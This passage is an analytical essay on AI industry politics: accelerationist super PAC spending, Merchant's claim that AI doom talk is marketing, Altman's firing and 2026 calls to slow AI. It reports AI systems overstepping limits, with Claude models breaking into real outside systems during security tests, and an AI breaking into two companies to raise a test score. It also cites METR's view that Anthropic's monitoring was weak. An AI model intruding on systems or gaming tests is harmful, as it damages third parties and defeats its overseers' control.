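Andreessen has since put money behind the manifesto's politics. In August 2025 a new group, Leading the Future, announced that it had $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, people at OpenAI and other backers. Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that the group aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. It works through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. The group wants light regulation and a single national law that would override the states' AI laws.

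Its biggest fight was in June 2026, in a Democratic primary in New York. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

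*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the November elections and lost all three. The most expensive was the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the group's victories were in safe seats, so they are weak evidence of its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs raise their win rates by backing candidates who would win anyway.

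Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day, which shows that many of them did not think the industry's interests were their own. The candidate races are weaker evidence that voters saw through the ideology, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and the three losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost without any AI money. Gage gives the same caution about groups on the other side, whose targets all lost.

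The spending totals are a bigger problem for the claim that accelerationism "serves capital". By Gage's count, the groups aligned with Leading the Future spent $27.9 million, while those that wanted stronger safeguards or tighter control of AI companies spent $44.4 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. This money may be self-interested too, since rules can help a large company by burdening smaller rivals, but it did not go toward promoting acceleration. The critique would be stronger if it claimed only that accelerationism serves investors who gain from speed and light regulation, such as Andreessen.

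It is hard to tell from Andreessen's donations whether he acts from self-interest or conviction. Someone who believes that delay kills would spend money to defeat Bores, and so would someone whose firm, as Mother Jones reports, has invested in dozens of AI companies. The manifesto seems to come from conviction. A purely calculating investor would hardly have listed "sustainability" and "trust and safety" among the enemy's slogans, because doing so alienated potential allies without gaining anything. The campaign for a national law looks more like self-interest. Andreessen says he believes in "local knowledge", yet he is funding a campaign for a law that would overrule fifty state legislatures, and one lenient set of rules is cheaper for his companies than fifty different ones. He could answer that a single large state can end up regulating the whole country.

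Andreessen is probably sincere, but that doesn't answer this charge, since people can honestly mistake their own interests for everyone's. A better test is what he does when his principles conflict with his interests. The manifesto ends with "It's time to build". In 2022 his home town of Atherton, California, considered a plan to allow just over 100 units of multifamily housing. A reader's comment under Farrell's essay quotes Vice's report that Andreessen tried to derail the plan, and a letter in which his wife objected that it would lower their home's value.

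## Merchant's case against both boosters and doomers

Andreessen lists "existential risk" among his enemies' slogans and says that the real danger is delaying AI. In March 2023, more than six months before the manifesto, Merchant wrote about AI executives with the opposite message, who kept saying publicly that their own products frightened them. A booster promotes AI as an almost unmixed good, while "doomer" is an often hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy or disempower humanity. Merchant distrusts both messages and thinks they help AI companies sell their products and draw attention away from the people AI is already hurting.

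### Fear as a sales pitch

Merchant's Los Angeles Times column, *Afraid of AI?*, came out the week Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of AI researchers called for a pause in AI development. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had just said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology. Merchant asked why an executive would keep telling people how worried he was about a product he was selling. He answered that talk of apocalypse is good marketing because it advertises how powerful the product is.

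Merchant thought talk of AI's power to transform the world worked on two kinds of customer. Ordinary users want to try something that might "unravel the world". Companies matter more, because Merchant expected OpenAI to earn most of its money from large contracts rather than $20 monthly subscriptions. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers automated factories in the 1970s and 1980s largely because they feared their competitors would do it first, whether or not the machines were much use. An executive who hears that AI will upend every industry has the same reason to buy it.

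Merchant also argued that OpenAI's conduct didn't match its warnings, because a company that truly feared its product would not "slap it onto a search engine", as Microsoft had just done with OpenAI's technology. Altman defended early release as a way for the company to find mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low". Merchant replied that the public would have to trust a firm that was becoming more secretive and hoped to take in $1 billion the next year.

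Finally, Merchant said that worry about an all-powerful AI tends to hide more immediate harms. Cheap software would devalue the work of copywriters, coders and artists, and it could also discriminate, spread misinformation and exploit artists' work without permission. But he also wrote that it is "perfectly legitimate to be afraid of the power of a new technology", and told readers to be nervous "for the right reasons".

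He also did not accuse the executives of lying. In an interview the next month with Hendrix (2023), *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, he said that many founders were "true believers" and that he didn't know how deliberate the strategy was. He described a feedback loop in which frightening statements win news coverage, which encourages more of them. In Merchant (2024), *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, he considered sincerity "immaterial" because the risks "serve marketing purposes regardless". His best example is OpenAI in 2019. In February the company said that a new text generator was too dangerous to release, which brought it admiring headlines. In March it announced that it would start a profit-making arm, and in July it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

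### What boosters and doomers share

Merchant told Hendrix that a "promise/fear" was driving interest in AI, as if the two were one thing. Altman offers both, since he has also said that AI will soon solve poverty and nuclear fusion. The blog post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (West Coast Stat Views, 2026) calls the conflict between optimists and doomsters "a sectarian disagreement", because both expect enormous change soon and differ only on whether it will be good.

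Merchant focuses on who is using AI on whom, while boosters and doomers both treat AI's power as the central fact. In his July 2026 podcast with Bateman, he said that in 200 years of automation, the question has been what managers can do with a machine, such as justify layoffs or sell worse goods at a lower price, and rarely whether it is powerful enough to replace a worker. A manager can discourage people from asking for a raise by hinting that AI is "waiting at the gate", even if the software could not do their jobs.

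Merchant takes the same approach to war. He and Bateman discussed Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used to choose targets. He said such a system can be devastating without being good, because it supplies more targets and gives officers something to rubber-stamp. He also mentioned reports that Anthropic's model Claude may have had a part in the accidental bombing of a girls' school in Iran, though he said nobody knew how large a part.

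But his own example shows that how powerful a system is matters too. Lavender is dangerous partly because it can produce targets much faster than a room of analysts could, and that speed is an ability even when its accuracy is poor. A government deciding which military systems to allow would need to know both what they can do and who will answer for their mistakes.

### Does fear sell AI?

Noble's managers were afraid of rival companies, not of their machines. An executive might buy AI after hearing that it could halve the wage bill, without believing that it could kill everyone. So Noble's history supports the claim that exaggerating AI's usefulness sells AI, but offers little evidence that warning of extinction does. Merchant's more recent evidence has the same limit. He told Bateman that finance chiefs and managers had spent two or three years buying AI for fear of missing out, and that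 the "fever" was breaking as they saw the bills.

Andreessen is harder for Merchant's thesis to explain. Merchant himself reports that Andreessen Horowitz took part in a $300 million fundraising by OpenAI in April 2023. Six months later Andreessen attacked talk of existential risk, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, kept raising. If a financial interest in AI can explain both Altman's warnings and Andreessen's contempt for them, it predicts neither. Merchant could answer that both men advertise AI's power, one as a danger and the other as a "universal problem solver". That may be true, but it would mean that a seller does not need fear, which leaves open the column's question of why anyone would choose it.

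The 2024 report contains a better answer. When Musk and Altman founded OpenAI, Google was far ahead in AI but had a reputation for "creepy" products. By presenting itself as the company that would handle a dangerous technology carefully, OpenAI could attract researchers, press and goodwill that might have gone to Google. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, later competed on safety too. This account explains why a new laboratory would stress danger while an investor with stakes in twenty AI start-ups would not.

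Merchant's thesis cannot explain people who warn about AI but don't sell it. The backers of a letter calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump (Fortune, 2025). Neither runs an AI laboratory. Musk fits the thesis much better, because he was quietly founding an AI company when he signed the 2023 call for a pause.

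The argument about release has a different weakness. If releasing a model shows insincerity and withholding it is advertising, nothing a company does could count against the thesis. In 2023 Merchant took OpenAI's wide release of its technology as a sign that the company was not truly afraid of it. In 2024 he described OpenAI's decision to withhold its 2019 text generator as good publicity. Critics treated Anthropic the same way in spring 2026, when it said its new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous to release to the public. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, quoted a writer who called this an old move in the industry. The suspicion is still reasonable. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointed out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the warning and that the company released the model two months later with some guardrails.

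Someone who fears AI might still build it. In 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This is a coherent reason to build something you fear, but it is also convenient, and every lab can use it about the others. Marcus took a more practical view in an earlier post, *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* He credited Anthropic with some restraint and passed on a friend's remark that outsiders cannot tell real concern from marketing, which is why governments should oversee releases; a regulator can test a model without knowing what its maker believes.

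### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, after Microsoft offered him a job and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him. Merchant wrote a column that month about the episode, in which investors prevailed over safety concerns.

It is not clear that the board removed Altman over safety. The board said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told staff that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI's work "benefits all of humanity", but the chief operating officer said later the same day that the removal had nothing to do with safety practices. The newsletter writer thezvi concluded in *OpenAI #12* that the safety explanation was false and that Altman's allies had spread much of it. As an example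 of what the board was unhappy about, Helen Toner, who was a member, later said that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024).

If the dispute was about safety, it counts against a simple version of the marketing thesis, because directors who saw safety as a slogan would hardly have thrown the company into chaos over it. A safety dispute would still fit what Merchant told Hendrix seven months earlier, that many people in AI are sincere but the prospect of huge profits is a "distorting factor". If the dispute was only about candour, it is little evidence of whether OpenAI's warnings were marketing. Either way, Toner's story supports Merchant on one point. OpenAI asked the public to trust it to release AI carefully, and the board that was supposed to supervise it did not know about its most important release.

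### Does talk of extinction hide nearer harms?

The editors of the journal *Nature* made the same complaint as Merchant. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing problems.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated different harms, including whether AI could cause them and how serious they would be.

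The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, than catastrophe. One result in Merchant's favor came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment found no such drop.

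This is good evidence that individuals can worry about both at once, but weaker evidence about institutions, because the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so a hearing about extinction could displace one about artists' rights even if every voter cared about both. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, extinction competes poorly for public attention, and campaigners who want support for regulation have a practical reason to follow Merchant's advice and talk about nearer harms.

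### What AI can do now

Merchant's doubts about AI's abilities have aged worse than the rest of his argument. In 2023 he told Hendrix that he was "intensely skeptical" that the technology was as powerful as its makers said, and guessed that in ten years it would be more capable but still "a similar variation on what's here now". By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859.

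Merchant now accepts that AI is useful, but he is still cautious. He told Bateman in July 2026 that it can write decent routine code that people have to check, and asked whether being right 96% of the time is good enough for most tasks. He did not know whether AI would be central or peripheral to an ordinary office in ten years. The effort of checking depends on the work. A computer checked every step of the Riemann proof, but no program can check a translation that way to confirm that it has kept the tone of the original.

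Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, whose theory is that people on the left deny that AI is world-changing because admitting it would upset their picture of the technology industry as "vapid and superficial". This resembles the marketing thesis, except that it questions the critics' motives instead of the industry's. Questioning their motives does not refute them, just as questioning Andreessen's does not refute him.

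Merchant's argument about work can hold even if AI becomes powerful. In *On Refusing AI*, he says protesters used to ask whether a particular product was good or bad, and now ask "do we want AI to exist in this space at all?" People can ask that even about excellent software. His remedy is more vulnerable. The Hollywood writers' strike worked because the studios needed writers. The more of a job AI can do, the less a strike will cost the employer, so workers who want a say may have to get it from legislatures, or bargain for it soon.

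### Break-ins and calls to slow down

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

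Anthropic's disclosure admitted carelessness to the corporate customers it wants to trust Claude with their systems, though a cynic could also see a model able to break into real systems as a good advertisement for its maker. The intrusions were real whatever the company hoped to gain by disclosing them. They also test Merchant's remark to Hendrix that "We are the agents here, not the machines". He could fairly say that people set up a bad test and are responsible for it. But no one had meant the models to attack real systems, and a workers' co-operative running the same model could have had the same accident. Giving workers control over AI decides whose purposes it is supposed to serve, but doesn't ensure that the model does what they intend.

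An outside review also fits poorly with the idea that AI companies exaggerate danger. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low in July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, Anthropic offered more reassurance than its evidence could support.

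On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 267 who did not give their names. Those 267 signatures are hard to explain as marketing, because an anonymous signature brings nobody good publicity.

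Still, a company gives up very little by asking for tools that someone might use later. The AI Daily Brief reported the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Merchant made a similar point about release in 2023. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had to pause its own model training after an AI system broke into the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to raise its score on a security test.

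Amodei has since asked for rules that would bind his own company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Someone who only wanted attention could have kept to vague warnings, which are less likely to constrain his company.

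However, rules can be good for business in other ways. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms use regulation to protect themselves. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that they allege the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

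Amodei's plan targets the few laboratories that train the most powerful models, so it would be less of a barrier to small start-ups than requiring everyone to have a licence. A different worry, raised in the lawsuit, is that if the leading companies all slow down together, none has to fear another pulling ahead, and customers wait longer for better products. That could be true even if the danger is real, which is a reason for a government to set the pace rather than leave it to an agreement among the companies.

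Merchant's podcast with Bateman came out three days after the letter, but neither of them mentions the letter. In April 2023, when many people thought the proposed six-month pause was silly, Merchant told Hendrix that it was a real option that a government could choose. His position is closer to the signers' than to that of Andreessen, who thinks any slowdown will cause deaths. But the signers work for AI companies, and a pause in training new models would not help a translator whose employer has already bought the current model.
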